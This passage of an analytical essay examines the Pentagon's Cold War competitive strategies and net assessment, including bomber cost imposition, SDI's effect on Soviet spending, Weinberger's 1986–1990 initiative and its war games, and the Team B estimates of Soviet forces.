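A ratio below 1 could still have favoured the United States, because the Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of the American one. The same amount of spending therefore took up about twice as large a share of it. If the aim was to take up a larger share of the Soviet economy than of the American one, the break-even ratio was about 0.5.

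The Soviets had other reasons to spend heavily on air defence. Remembering 1941, they might have built strong defences even against a much smaller bomber force. Ekman, citing Stephen Rosen, also concedes that the air defence service's interests and power might have led to the same spending whatever the United States did.

The size of the American bomber force in the 1950s also complicates the example. The United States had built the B-47 and the B-52 in large numbers to fight a nuclear war, and the last B-52 left the factory in 1962, four years before McNamara made his argument about costs. The Soviet Union built defences in response to these aircraft, but hardly in response to a strategy of cost imposition. To judge the strategy, an analyst would have to exclude the early bombers from the American total and the defences against them from the Soviet total, and measure only the effect of keeping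 the bomber force and adding to it after the mid-1960s.

One possible test is to compare Soviet work on air defences after President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 and after President Reagan revived it in 1981. If new bombers were driving Soviet spending, the work should have slowed after the first decision and picked up after the second, allowing for the delay of a five-year plan. If the service's routine was driving the spending, neither decision should have made much difference. Ekman quotes another author's remark that nobody had made a detailed case study of the contest, particularly one using Russian sources.

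Ekman calls the contest "a qualified success" for the United States, pending better evidence. Even that may be generous, because although the Soviets spent a great deal on stopping bombers, the available figures do not show how much less they would have spent if the United States had bought fewer.

The effect also depends on whether the extra money was added to the Soviet military budget or taken from other parts of it. In January 1987 The Christian Science Monitor reported, from Weinberger's own account, that Soviet defence spending had levelled off over the previous decade. If the total was roughly flat, more money for air defence probably meant less for tanks or missiles. That would have done little to exhaust the Soviet economy, but it would still have been useful to the United States, since a surface-to-air missile in Siberia does not threaten West Germany. Frank Carlucci, who succeeded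 Weinberger, denied that competitive strategies were meant to bankrupt the Soviet Union and said the purpose was to influence how it allocated its resources.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced a research program on defences against nuclear missiles, including weapons in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Some admirers believe that SDI helped end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, has always felt that SDI played some part, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

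Weinberger did not list raising Soviet costs among the aims of SDI. The Department of Defense's *Draft 1988 Annual Defense Report* (1986) justifies the program as insurance in case the Soviets built a national missile defence first, as a way to make them less confident that an attack would succeed, and ultimately as a way to make ballistic missiles obsolete. Making missiles obsolete would have imposed a cost in Andre's sense, because the Soviets had invested so heavily in them. Ekman reports that Daniel Goure, in an overview of the Pentagon's initiative, counted SDI as a success but conceded that it had no explicit connection with competitive strategies.

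The argument about costs depends on what the Soviets did, but most writing about SDI has relied on American sources, as *The Strategic Offense Initiative* in Physics Today points out. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the party adviser on defence whom Hines had also interviewed. The papers include copies of official decisions and notes Kataev took at the time.

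At first the papers seem to support SDI's admirers. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two very large research programs, D-20 for ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 for space-based and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defence.

But most of the projects in these programs were older than SDI. Work on Skif, a space-based laser weapon, had begun in 1976, and the government had approved a new missile defence for Moscow in 1978. SK-1000 also covered almost every Soviet satellite and launcher project of the time, including the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the defence industry bundled the projects to get more reliable funding. An American analyst who saw only the total could have concluded that SDI had provoked a gigantic response.

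The Soviets soon lost interest in copying the American program. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI, the Politburo asked for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. The proposals the leadership approved the following year included missiles with shorter-burning engines, to give the defence less time to hit them; a version of the large SS-18 missile with eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets early in the flight; and simple anti-satellite weapons.

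Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviets intended to deploy the main missile countermeasures only if arms control failed, so they put none into service. By 1990 only three anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests, two of them anti-satellite weapons and the third a gliding warhead designed to evade defences.

Podvig concludes that SDI did not add substantially to the Soviet military burden or discourage the Soviets from investing in missiles, and that it gave them a reason to improve their missiles. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on limits to SDI in 1987, when it was confident in its countermeasures. According to the documents, the cost of military programs did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988.

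The conclusion about cost is the least certain. Podvig gives no totals in rubles and infers that the burden was small because the projects were old and most never got beyond research on paper. He also says that the industry used SDI to increase its funding, so SDI probably did lead to some extra spending. Still, his evidence is much better than the evidence offered for a large burden. Ekman credits SDI with prompting Gorbachev's admission that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete militarily, but he also uses it as an example of the Soviets choosing not to compete. If they chose not to compete, they may have lost something, but they would not have spent much on the competition.

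The American cost is easier to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Biennial Budget* reports that the Pentagon proposed spending about $5.2 billion on SDI in fiscal year 1988 and $6.3 billion in 1989. To reach a cost-exchange ratio of 1 for those two years, the program would have had to cause about $11.5 billion in extra Soviet spending. Nothing in Kataev's papers suggests a response on that scale.

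### When a rival will respond as hoped

According to Andre, the Pentagon's guidelines call for a specific opponent that is reasonably rational and therefore reasonably predictable. They advise planners to use the opponent's lasting predispositions and provoke a response that fits its values and interests, since a response that goes against them is harder to predict. Ekman adds that cost imposition can succeed only if planners predict the response correctly and count the costs accurately, including nonfinancial ones.

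Bombers met the first condition well because the Soviets had long feared air attack and had a powerful service whose job was to prevent it. But the more strongly a rival is predisposed to spend money on something, the more likely it is to do so without encouragement. A planner therefore needs a rival that is inclined to respond but has not already decided to spend the money, and such cases may be rare.

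The rival must also have no cheap way to respond. The Soviet Union could answer SDI by improving its missiles, which it was already good at building. It had no similarly cheap way to defend a 12,000-mile border against aircraft, although it could in principle have decided that American missiles made air defence pointless.

Gray's account of Soviet planning also undermines much of the case for cost imposition. He argues that the overall level of American defence spending influenced the Soviets much more than any single weapon did, and that they designed their major programs mainly to carry out their own long-standing missions. If American weapons rarely provoked a major Soviet program, they rarely drained the Soviet budget either. This view suited Gray, who was criticising people who opposed new American missiles on the grounds that the Soviets would respond by building more. He does allow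 that Soviet forces tried to find tactical answers to particular American weapons, and air defence may be the best example.

### Playing on a rival's fears

A strategy that works by frightening a rival can also make war by mistake more likely. For example, a leader might receive a warning of an attack without knowing whether it is true. Suppose waiting would bring the country a loss of 100 if the warning is true and no loss if it is false. Striking first would bring a loss of 80 in either case, because some of the other side's weapons would survive and hit back. With these numbers, a leader who cares only about limiting the expected loss would strike first only if the warning seemed more than 80 percent likely to be true.

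If the other side's new weapons raise the loss from waiting to 120, the threshold falls to 67 percent (80 ÷ 120). If the weapons also reach their targets faster, the leader has less time to discover that a warning is false. A leader who already believes that the other side is planning an attack will find any warning more convincing.

All of this applied to some extent in the early 1980s. Podvig describes how the Soviets saw SDI alongside more accurate American missiles and the coming deployment in Europe of missiles that could in theory hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Together these looked like a coordinated attempt to change the nuclear balance. The Soviets thought an American missile defence would be most useful against the few missiles they had left after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts likewise expected Soviet defences to be more useful against a weakened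 American retaliation than against a full attack. The Soviets also worked hard to make sure that Moscow's defences could intercept the Pershing II, one of the new missiles in Europe.

Hines's Soviet witnesses had described the same fear of an American first strike, and a military that apparently kept open the option of striking first.

It is less clear how close this fear came to causing a war. Historians still disagree about whether Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, made Soviet leaders expect a real attack. Hines's witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, and leaders can believe that an enemy is preparing for war without expecting an imminent attack.

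Soviet behaviour in 1983 also looks fairly calm in Podvig's documents. That August the government proposed a treaty to ban weapons in space and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons. The commission that supervised the defence industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter, none on a topic that could be linked to SDI. The later work on countermeasures followed ordinary schedules, with some weapons not due until the mid-1990s. This is evidence against a general panic, but it is much weaker evidence of what commanders would have done with an ambiguous radar warning during a crisis.

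Some competitive strategies are much more dangerous than others. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, so both sides have time to check a warning, and surface-to-air missiles cannot attack the other side's cities. Andre says the Pentagon hoped to steer the competition towards such areas, which were more stable and less threatening. But another of Weinberger's favourite examples was antisubmarine warfare, where American skill had led the Soviets to spend heavily on protecting their submarines and to keep much of their fleet near home. Some of those submarines carried the missiles the Soviet Union would have used to retaliate, so it became riskier for the Soviets to wait in a crisis as the United States got better at finding them.

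## Getting the Pentagon to adopt competitive strategies, 1986 to 1990

Caspar Weinberger wanted the whole Pentagon to use competitive strategies deliberately, rather than leave them to a few officials' rough estimates. In February 1986 he told Congress that they would be a major theme of his department for the rest of the Reagan administration. That August he wrote to senior officials that he meant to "institutionalize competitive thinking." He acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, by then dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, who had known Marshall at RAND.

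Andre's review is the fullest account of what followed, but he had a stake in the initiative. His employer, the contractor SAIC, had been developing methods for long-term competition since 1985 with Marshall's funding. He wrote the review for the Pentagon's Competitive Strategies Office, as the first of three phases of research, and he wanted the initiative to continue. He is still frank that much of its work was poor, and those criticisms are easier to trust than his accusations against the initiative's opponents.

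### A longer view than the budget

The Pentagon already had a yearly process in which the services proposed programs and the secretary's staff reviewed them. Budget planners looked about six years ahead and gave later years only cursory attention, but Weinberger wanted competitive strategists to look ahead two decades or more. The strategists could also pick a few promising areas and ignore the rest, while budget planners had to cover the entire defence program.

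Budget planners also paid less attention to the Soviets than competitive strategists did. According to Andre, the planners mostly reacted to changes in funding, development delays and weaknesses in American forces. If NATO had too few tanks, for example, they would ask how many more the Army could afford. A competitive strategist might ask what Soviet tank armies depended on, whether NATO could attack that more cheaply, and how the Soviets would respond.

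Weinberger's staff presented the new approach as a complement to the budget process. But in May 1987, before anyone had proposed a strategy, Weinberger announced that he would write the chosen strategies into the department's programs and give them priority, so every service now had a reason to care which ones were chosen.

He chaired a Competitive Strategies Council that included the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the civilian heads of the services. A steering group chose the topics. Allison and Dennis Kloske, an adviser to the deputy secretary, led it at first, and Kloske later led it alone. Four officers and an assistant, all in temporary posts, handled the daily work from a former conference room on the Pentagon's ground floor.

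The first products were lists that Weinberger requested. He asked his acquisition staff for the ten most advantageous technologies and the ten most advantageous weapons, and the Joint Chiefs for the military's most important tasks. Officials argued over the weapons and technologies because a place on the list might bring funding. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took sixteen months to turn the first draft of its list into a final one, mainly because of old rivalries over which service should do what. The teams that developed the strategies made little use of any of the lists.

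### Task Force I

The first of these teams, Task Force I, started work on 20 July 1987. Its fifteen members had ninety days to find ways of making the Soviets doubt that they could carry out a conventional offensive in Central Europe. Data on the subject were plentiful, but the Pentagon had already studied it more thoroughly than almost any other. In January 1988, *Discriminate Deterrence*, the report of the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, criticised American planners for concentrating on two extreme threats, one of which was a massive Warsaw Pact attack on Central Europe. Marshall had chaired one of the commission's working groups.

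Task Force I began with a list of more than 100 Soviet vulnerabilities. It narrowed these to 38 possible leverage points, of which only 19 were of direct military interest to the Pentagon, and after more combining and discarding it proposed four strategies:

- Attack Soviet air bases in phases, with unmanned aircraft in the lead, so that fewer Soviet aircraft could take off.
- Use a network of sensors and long-range mobile weapons to hit advancing Soviet units from beyond the range of their artillery.
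- Block the moves that Soviet commanders had planned in advance, and use direct attack and deception to stop their headquarters from organising new ones.
- Prepare large offensives in several parts of the world, because the Soviets seemed to dread a long war on many fronts.

Everyone on the council judged the three strategies for fighting in Europe feasible. The Secretary of the Navy gave the global strategy the highest priority, but the secretaries of the Army and the Air Force considered it infeasible. The regional commanders for the Atlantic and the Pacific ranked it first, and the commander for Europe ranked it last.

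A committee of intelligence chiefs reviewed the proposals and reported in June 1988. It found Task Force I's choice of Soviet vulnerabilities essentially sound and thought the strategies could strengthen deterrence if NATO committed itself to them. The global strategy was again the exception. It relied on nine assumed vulnerabilities, of which the committee found one valid, five valid only under certain conditions, and three invalid. The committee called the strategy "not viable as proposed," though it saw some promise in applying it selectively.

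It is less clear how new the proposals were. David Kern and Eddie Daniel, two naval officers who wrote a chapter of Tritten's *Case Studies in Strategic Planning* (1990), observed that all four fitted doctrines and programs the services already had, such as the Army's plans for striking deep behind the front and the Air Force's stealth bomber. Andre noticed that Task Force I mostly favoured missiles, mines, unmanned aircraft and communications equipment, and said little about the manned aircraft and other major systems the services most wanted. He thought the Air Force officer who argued for unmanned aircraft had risked his career. Both descriptions can be right, since a service may like an idea about how to fight but not want to give up its favourite aircraft to fund it.

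### The war games

In February 1988 the council asked a new War Game Committee to find out within six months whether the strategies would work. The Joint Staff's analysts said they were too busy, so the committee used three contractors. Two ran computer models of the fighting, and the third organised exercises in which specialists on the Soviet Union played the other side.

The committee told the council in September that the strategies would strengthen deterrence. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, gave the initiative preliminary approval after hearing the results. Aviation Week (1988) reported that the games had confirmed the initiative's potential advantages.

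The games could not support that much confidence. The committee had too little time to run its models repeatedly with different assumptions, so it could not tell how much the results depended on any one of them. It also compared existing forces using existing plans with new weapons using new plans, which left unclear whether any difference in results came from the weapons, the plans or the combination. To find out, it would have had to simulate the existing forces with the new plans, and the new weapons with the existing plans. The source of the difference matters because a new plan may cost very little. The Joint Staff pointed out this flaw, and Andre concedes that the criticism was technically correct.

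The committee did not consider what NATO would have to give up to pay for the new weapons either. An army will usually do better in a simulation if it gets extra weapons for nothing, but with a fixed budget it might have to cut its tanks to buy them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989), which supported the initiative, reported early cost estimates of $15 billion to $60 billion over six years. Later Pentagon estimates were $20 billion to $25 billion a year, two to ten times the earlier annual rate.

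The Soviets might also have found cheap countermeasures. One of the new weapons was an artillery shell that released several small munitions, each of which would search for a tank while descending by parachute. The Heritage Foundation noted that smoke, decoys or electronic deception could fool the sensors, and that crews could park their tanks under trees or beside buildings. It also recalled that in the mid-1980s the Soviets had surprised NATO with explosive armour that made nearly all its hand-held anti-tank weapons obsolete.

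Most secret programs were also missing from the games. The committee asked for access to them in March 1988, and a review group later drew up an initial list of 17 relevant programs, but the committee could include only two special aircraft. Technology was supposed to be one of the main American advantages, so the games probably left out some of the strongest weapons and some of the highest costs.

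The Pentagon's office for program analysis started another study in 1989 to see how much the results varied. The office stopped before the second phase, which would have tested Soviet countermeasures, apparently because hardly anyone in the department was still working on competitive strategies.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had meanwhile examined the design of the games at the request of Representative Andy Ireland. Its May 1990 report, "Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies," showed that the games were poor evidence that the strategies would succeed, though it did not show that they would fail.

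Andre complained that GAO had raised no major problem the participants did not already know about, and that it should have waited for the further studies. But if the participants knew about the problems, officials should not have treated the strategies as validated. His claim that critics held these games to a higher standard than most is more convincing. GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987) examined three simulations of Army air defences and found that they represented combat only to a limited extent and that the Pentagon's efforts to validate them were weak.

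### "Who gets to decide"

A retired officer who had dealt with the initiative told Andre that its basic problem was "who gets to decide." In the officer's view, the services should propose the defence budget and the secretary should approve it with as few changes as possible. Weinberger and Carlucci wanted a larger role. In February 1988 Carlucci told the services to leave room in their budget proposals for the ideas of Task Force I. William Taft, the deputy secretary, signed a list of programs for special protection. According to the chapter in Tritten, several Navy officials worried that Army and Air Force programs would benefit at the Navy's expense.

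General Robert Herres, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, insisted that the council's proposals go through the normal planning and budget process. The Heritage Foundation argued that this would in effect have given the chiefs a veto. When Kloske met the chiefs in September 1988, they said they supported the concept but objected to the rush to use it in the fiscal year 1990 budget. The chiefs had budgets to protect, but their objections were sound. They pointed out that the war games were preliminary and had ignored trade-offs, and they thought the work could not properly inform budget decisions before 1992.

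Andre saw mainly obstruction. He accuses the Joint Staff of trying to stop the initiative at the start, and then to discredit it, take control of it and silence its best advocates. He also reports a widespread suspicion that some senior officials kept asking for studies so that the secretary could not act. He documents several delays, but his evidence about motives is mostly what he and his colleagues believed.

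The Joint Staff statements he quotes are milder. In early 1989 it called the war game work "generally supportable." In January 1990 General Colin Powell, the new chairman, sent Defense Secretary Richard Cheney the final review, which expressed serious reservations about cost and about whether industry could produce the weapons. Powell still thought the work would be useful in deciding the size and shape of the forces, though he may have just been being polite about an initiative that was no longer a threat. The Joint Staff was not opposed to all long-range thinking. In 1988 it began to examine what strategy and forces the United States would need without the Soviet army as an enemy, according to the foreword to Jaffe (1993), a history published by the chairman's own office.

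On 30 November 1988, less than two months before the administration left office, Taft sent Kloske a memorandum that, according to Andre, effectively derailed the initiative. Taft barred the use of secret programs in the games for the rest of the administration and called for more analysis of whether the results were reliable. He also required the games to reflect current war plans before any later test of secret programs. This last condition defeated much of the purpose, because Task Force I was supposed to look for new ways of fighting. Participants believed that the services and the Joint Staff had arranged for the memorandum and that Carlucci had told Taft to sign it. Andre says independent sources confirmed this but does not name them.

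George Bush's endorsement during his presidential campaign gave the initiative a chance to recover, but Cheney showed little interest at first. In March 1989 Norman Augustine, the head of the defence company Martin Marietta, sent him a personal memorandum about the initiative's future on behalf of an advisory panel. It came back weeks later with several assistants' initials, and the Competitive Strategies Office later heard that Cheney's staff had never shown it to him. A second task force had studied long-range non-nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, but reviewers found its report too general to act on, and the department dropped the subject.

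The Competitive Strategies Office moved to five levels below the secretary and shrank to a single officer, while Marshall's permanent office survived until 2025. In July 1990 a new group began to consider how to adapt competitive strategies to a changed world. By then communist rule had collapsed across Eastern Europe, and the war that Task Force I had studied was much less likely, so the task force's proposals would have needed rethinking even without resistance from the services.

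### Soviet reactions

The many Soviet articles about the initiative included harsh personal attacks on the secretary of defense and Kloske. An article in the party journal *Kommunist* in early 1988 called competitive strategies an economic plan to bankrupt the Soviet Union, according to the chapter in Tritten. The article treated SDI and American policy on technology transfer as parts of the plan. SDI was not formally part of the initiative, so the article described something larger and more coherent than what the Pentagon was doing.

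Andre thought the Soviets understood competitive strategies well and took them very seriously, and he suggests that the initiative may have had more effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States. That is possible, but the articles show only that Soviet writers were paying attention, not that Moscow changed its spending. Andre also suggests that the Soviets may have hoped to get the program cancelled, which would have given them a reason to sound alarmed. Kloske's staff had a reason to take the alarm at face value, because they collected the quotations for the council in December 1988, when the initiative was in trouble and they needed evidence that it mattered.

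### Signs of the label without the method

An organisation can adopt the vocabulary of competitive strategies and carry on much as before. The Pentagon's experience suggests several signs of this, although any one of them alone may only mean that people were short of time.

- Existing programs acquire the new name. When Weinberger's staff asked which programs supported competitive strategies, a senior official from one service replied that its current budget proposal was "a competitive strategy." Kern and Daniel warned in Tritten's volume that a fashionable idea can turn into rhetoric and budget gimmicks.
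- Nobody has diagnosed the rivalry first. In the summer of 1987 Marshall asked for a paper on how the world might change, and a year later Kloske's group asked the intelligence agencies for several possible Soviet futures. The agencies' outline began with military doctrine and left politics and economics until late, and they never produced a satisfactory paper. The planners therefore had little help in thinking about Gorbachev's reforms.
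- The plan stops after the first move. Task Force I spent most of its time on what the United States should do and had little left for the Soviet response. Andre judged that it was really looking about five years ahead instead of fifteen or more.
- Nobody plays the rival. The second task force asked for money to hold planning games with experts on Soviet thinking. The steering group refused, partly because it wanted the members' own opinions.
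- There is only one serious option. Both task forces settled early on the ideas they liked and spent the rest of their time refining them.
- The strategy is a shopping list. Kern and Daniel thought Americans were especially likely to overvalue technology, and a list of weapons does not explain how anyone would use them to gain an advantage.
- People repeat success stories without checking them. Kern and Daniel doubted Weinberger's example of bombers and air defences, because American spy planes, which flew over the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, could also have prompted the Soviets to spend more on air defence.
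- Nothing changes as a result. The council met six times and by Andre's account had some excellent discussions, but it never recommended a decision that bore directly on the long-term competition with the Soviet Union, and neither Weinberger nor Carlucci ever made one.

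## Whether net assessment has made threat estimates more moderate

Weinberger's initiative led to few decisions, but Marshall's office wrote net assessments for decades, both before and after it. If net assessment corrects the faults of force counting and worst-case planning, those assessments should have been more accurate than the official estimates of the time.

Lowering a threat estimate can make it less accurate. Suppose a rival eventually builds 100 missiles. If officials forecast 150 and a net assessor forecasts 110, the assessor's estimate is lower and more accurate. If officials forecast 60 and the assessor forecasts 90, the assessor's estimate is higher but still more accurate. If officials forecast 110 and the assessor forecasts 60, the assessor's estimate is lower but less accurate. A fair test should therefore compare what officials believed, what the net assessor concluded and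 what later evidence showed. It should also account for assessments that shifted concern from one danger to another.

Secrecy makes this test hard to apply. In 2014, the political scientist Michael Desch counted roughly 25 net assessments, of which the Pentagon had declassified one. His count appears in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a review in The National Interest of *The Last Warrior*, a biography of Marshall by Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who had both worked for him.

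### What the known cases show

The cases below come mainly from two journalistic accounts, a sympathetic one by Zachary Shore, a historian at the Naval Postgraduate School (*Yoda in the Pentagon*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011), and a hostile one by Ken Silverstein (*The Man From ONA*, The Nation, 1999).

| Subject | Common view at the time | The office's view | Later evidence | Effect on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
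| Soviet forces in a long war, 1970s | Large stocks of weapons made them formidable | Poor repair capacity would wear them down | No war tested it | Lowered |
| Soviet northern fleet, 1976–78 | Submarines would attack American reinforcements in the Atlantic | The fleet would mainly defend home waters | Peacetime operations fitted the office's view | Moved |
| Soviet economy, 1988 | About 60 percent of the American one | A quarter to a third | Probably smaller than the CIA thought, but still disputed | Lowered for the long run |
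| Chinese forces, mid-1990s | Modest, with many old weapons | Soon able to defeat the United States in a regional war | A large build-up over the following decades | Raised |

The finding about repairs came from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, which Israel won with 2,100 tanks against 4,500. Marshall's team found that Israeli tanks returned to battle three times on average, while the Egyptians used each tank only until it was damaged. If every Arab tank fought once and every Israeli tank fought four times, Israel could send tanks into battle 8,400 times, compared with 4,500 times for its enemies. This calculation exaggerates the effect of repair crews because, as Marshall pointed out, Israel could recover its tanks only where it controlled the battlefield.

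The team then found the same weakness in the Soviet forces, whose conscripts could do few repairs themselves. The Soviet air force bought six engines for every engine position on its aircraft, compared with one and a quarter for the United States. This finding was reassuring about a long war, but less so about the short offensive that NATO feared in the 1980s.

In the north, the Soviets were holding back submarines that American experts had expected to head for the Atlantic. Marshall remembered what Norwegian officers had told him in 1964 about Soviet air defences, and concluded that the Soviets wanted to protect the area and the missile submarines in it. This made the Atlantic look safer, but the United States now also knew where to hunt for those missile submarines, which was a danger in a crisis.

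The office's view of the Soviet economy is harder to judge. Marshall told Shore that his office had correctly put the military burden at 30 to 35 percent of Soviet output, but the better Russian evidence points to the low or middle teens. High estimates could also cause alarm. According to Silverstein, Schlesinger got more money from Congress by using one of the office's first studies, in which it accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet military spending and power. The office also did not foresee the Soviet collapse. At a conference that Marshall led in 1988, experts concluded that the Soviet economy would probably have declined by 2008. Marshall later admitted that the speed of the Soviet withdrawal in 1989 had surprised him.

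### Team B

People often associate the office with the Team B exercise of 1976, which also set out to correct mirror-imaging. The American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Soviet strategic forces every year. A board of outside advisers to the president thought the estimates understated Soviet progress, and in August 1975 its chairman proposed that outsiders analyse the same data. William Colby, the director of the CIA, deferred the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it.

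The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) describes three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. According to its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel's task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimators believed. The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat, and gave them at most twelve weeks.

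Pipes's panel argued that satellites and listening devices revealed much about Soviet weapons but little about Soviet motives. It said official analysts had filled the gap with American assumptions, such as the beliefs that nuclear war would be suicide and that a country with an adequate deterrent would stop building. The panel relied more on Russian history, military doctrine and official statements. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and eventually global hegemony, that they thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

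In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, compared these claims with the later record. He found that nearly all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong, and that its corrections on specific weapons had always made the threat look larger. For example, the panel expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had 235. It also worried that the Soviets would convert their mobile SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range, which they never did.

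The panel's reasoning about submarines was worse than its numbers. The Soviets had spent heavily on new ways of detecting submarines, but American intelligence had found no working system. The panel thought this was hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It was treating the failure to find a system as a possible sign that one existed, so finding nothing could not lower the estimate.

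Missile accuracy mattered more, because it determined whether the Soviets could destroy American missiles in their silos. Before the exercise, American analysts thought warheads from the newest Soviet missiles typically missed by about 470 metres. Afterwards they generally assumed 400 metres. According to the documents Podvig found, the real distance was 650 to 700 metres, so even the earlier estimate, which Team B had attacked as complacent, overstated Soviet accuracy.

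Analysts then estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically miss by 220 to 280 metres, whereas Soviet planners expected 350 to 400. Under the usual approximation for attacks on silos, assuming a miss of 250 metres instead of 375 makes a warhead look 2.25 times as effective. In 1981 American estimators thought the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman missiles by aiming two warheads at each silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991.

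How much Team B contributed to this is less clear. Podvig believes the panel influenced official estimates of Soviet intentions. Garthoff thought its direct effect was small and that new evidence explained the changes in the weapons estimates. He had publicly criticised this view of Soviet intentions since 1978, so he was not a neutral judge.

The panel was also partly right about intentions, since Hines's interviews confirmed that the Soviets had sought superiority. But Burr and Savranskaya write that the Soviets wanted more missiles than the United States had because they feared falling behind. Pipes's panel had played down such fear as an excuse Americans were too ready to make for the Soviets.

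Team B's members wrote that they had not attempted "anything like a net assessment." They described what the Soviets wanted without assessing whether the Soviets could get it, and mentioned American forces only to put certain Soviet programs in perspective. Marshall was one of six experts who briefed the panel, but he was not a member.

Pipes's panel also corrected mirror-imaging differently from Loftus and Marshall, who had studied how rival Soviet institutions pulled policy in different directions. The panel described the Soviet Union as a "giant conglomerate" that used weapons, trade and diplomacy for a common purpose. Podvig's evidence, like Hines's interviews, favours the institutional approach. He adds that the cost of converting silos influenced which new missiles the Soviets built.

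The panel itself engaged in mirror-imaging when it assessed the Backfire. It argued that the Soviets could use the aircraft against the United States because the Americans planned to refuel their FB-111, which had a shorter range, on its way to Soviet targets. But the Soviets assigned the Backfire to missions closer to home.

The Senate committee concluded that the choice of the panel's members had predetermined its result. Senator Gary Hart objected that a national estimate should not rest mainly on "worst case" analysis. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that it was reasonable to ask critics what the official analysts had missed, just as it would have been reasonable in 1962 to ask people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. This was a fair point, but critics who all expect the same kind of error will probably miss the opposite kind. The committee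 wanted broader panels and separate net assessments that compared Soviet strengths and weaknesses with American ones.

### When the moderate estimate is wrong

Team B's supporters did have a real intelligence failure to point to. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked with Marshall at RAND, found that American forecasts had often fallen short of what the Soviets later deployed. Garthoff's figures in the CIA volume bear this out for long-range missiles in the 1960s:

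| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest forecasts, expected only 600 to 900 in its 1964 dissent. The estimators assumed the Soviets wanted a satisfactory deterrent and would not try to match the United States. Garthoff found this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and had chosen to build more than 1,000.

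The estimators had made a similar mistake about missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviets needed 250 launchers, but the total reached 709. Loftus and Marshall's work on the Soviet fear of another attack from the west suggested a higher number. If the estimators had taken it more seriously, their forecast might have been more accurate.

Low forecasts can also lead to exaggerated ones later. Garthoff traces part of the alarm of the 1970s to underestimates in the 1960s, when officials expected the Soviets to stop at a few hundred missiles. After the Soviets kept building, it was easier to believe that they would never stop.

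But Wohlstetter's finding was a poor guide to the next decade. In the early 1980s American analysts forecast that Soviet intercontinental missiles would carry about 10,000 warheads by 1988, while according to Podvig the Soviets planned to level off at 6,200 to 6,500. Raising every forecast after 1974 to correct for past underestimates would have made this one less accurate.

### China and Air-Sea Battle

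After the Soviet collapse, the office examined other possible opponents. According to Silverstein, it concluded in 1991 that North Korea could destroy Seoul within ten days and that American forces could do little about it. He thought North Korea's later food shortages had discredited this conclusion, but a country with food shortages can still have a lot of artillery.

In the mid-1990s the office turned to China. One study concluded that the Chinese military was modernising so fast that it would soon be able to defeat the United States in a regional war. RAND, working for the office, estimated Chinese defence spending at about $140 billion a year. Silverstein objected that this was more than twice the other high estimates and seven to eight times the usual low ones. A third study, from 1997, concluded that China saw the United States as a declining power and planned to exploit its military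 weaknesses.

Silverstein had good reason to be sceptical in 1999. Most Chinese soldiers had 25-year-old weapons, and the air force had no long-range bombers. But Ekman's figures showed that by the end of 2012 China could have closed most of Taiwan's fighter bases with a small fraction of its missiles. The office had recognised the direction of change. If the office meant that China could win within a few years, its forecast was much too early, but "soon" is Silverstein's paraphrase, and nobody can check the date without the study. The United States and China have not fought a war that would test the forecast.

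China's later build-up is consistent with Krepinevich's claim, in the article that CNAS carried, that the office had recognised China's plan to overturn the American-led order. It is also consistent with a narrower aim of keeping American forces away from China's coast. Desch accepts that China became the main strategic challenge for the United States, but says that many other strategists saw this coming without Marshall's help. He also argues that the office's preoccupation with China and high-tech warfare led it to overlook terrorism before the attacks of September 2001.

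Air-Sea Battle, the concept for war with China that the office later championed, shows that an office can be right about a threat and still recommend a dangerous response. Chinese missiles were a real danger to American bases, but that did not make it necessary to begin a war with strikes on Chinese radar. Strikes that disable a nuclear power's radar may look to its leaders like the start of a larger attack. The United States could also protect its bases by building stronger shelters and spare runways, as Ekman recommended.

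### Critics and defenders

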